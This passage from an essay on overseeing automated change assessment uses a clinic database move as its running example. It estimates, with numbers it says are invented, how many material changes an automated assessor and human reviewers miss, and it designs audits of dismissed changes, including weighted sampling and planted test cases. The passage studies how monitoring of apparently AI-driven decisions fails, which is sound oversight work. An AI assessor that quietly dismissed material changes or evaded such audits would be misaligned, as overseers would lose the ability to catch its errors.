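| Phone line moves into the building | All hold | Flags it only if it knows the copy slows the network | Gets a call if the assessor flags it |

The arrangement handles the opening and the disk space without any judgement at the time. It handles the storm only if the clinic has a weather feed and the assessor connects the weather to the plan. The phone line is harder still, because somebody needs to have recorded a side effect of the plan beforehand. The deletion needs a person, but nobody has to be called at midnight. On Thursday, the reviewer could have approved a plan that keeps the old database until Monday, when someone confirms that reception works.

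Some invented numbers show where the remaining errors would occur. Suppose that, in the organisation with 1,000 changes a week, 4 of the 10 material changes break a listed condition. Software stops all 4. The assessor flags 80 per cent of the other 6 and 2 per cent of the 990 harmless changes, so the reviewer receives about 25 cases. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the material changes among these, the organisation stops 8.3 material changes a week and misses 1.7. The reviewer wrongly clears about 0.5 of those, and the assessor dismisses the other 1.2 without any person hearing of them.

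These rates are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the assessor. If it flagged only 30 per cent of unlisted material changes, a rate similar to that of the agents that detected fewer than 30 per cent of relevant events, the total would fall to 5.6.

### Auditing the changes nobody acted on

To audit dismissed changes, the organisation needs a record of them. Surapani and colleagues argue that people can contest an agent's action only if they can reconstruct who authorised it, on what basis and under what influence. The same applies to a dismissal, so the record should contain the change, the plan it might have affected, the information available at the time and the assessor's reason for dismissing it.

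An independent person could audit the cases and ask the original reviewer about any that depend on unwritten reasons. The auditor shouldn't be another copy of the assessor, which would probably repeat its mistakes, or a manager who would miss targets when plans stop. The auditor should see only what was known at the time. Otherwise, the same decision to dismiss a storm would look careless if the storm cut the power and wise if it blew over.

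Random sampling finds few of the material changes that an assessor wrongly dismisses. In the invented organisation, the assessor dismisses about 971 changes a week, and 1.2 of them are material. An auditor who checks 50 at random, at ten minutes each, spends over eight hours a week and finds a missed change about once every 16 weeks. Even 1,000 checks with no missed change would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, or nearly three missed changes a week.

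Sampling the doubtful cases more heavily works better if the assessor can rank its own doubts. Suppose the 100 dismissed changes it rated most worrying contain 0.9 of the 1.2 material ones. Checking 40 of those and 10 of the rest takes the same eight hours but finds a missed change about every three weeks. The auditor still needs to check the 10 because any change the assessor completely misunderstood will be among those it rated harmless. When estimating the overall rate, the auditor must give each error among the 10 much more weight, because each of those checks represents about 87 dismissed changes.

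An auditor who finds nothing wrong for weeks will probably start to skim, so the organisation should test the auditor with planted changes, just as it can test reviewers.

Sampling dismissed changes can't reveal a change that no software detected. If the clinic has no weather feed, the storm won't be in the log. To look for such gaps, the organisation could pick a few completed plans each month and ask someone to check sources outside the system for what happened between approval and action. Finding one storm this way would be enough reason to add a weather feed for every later move.
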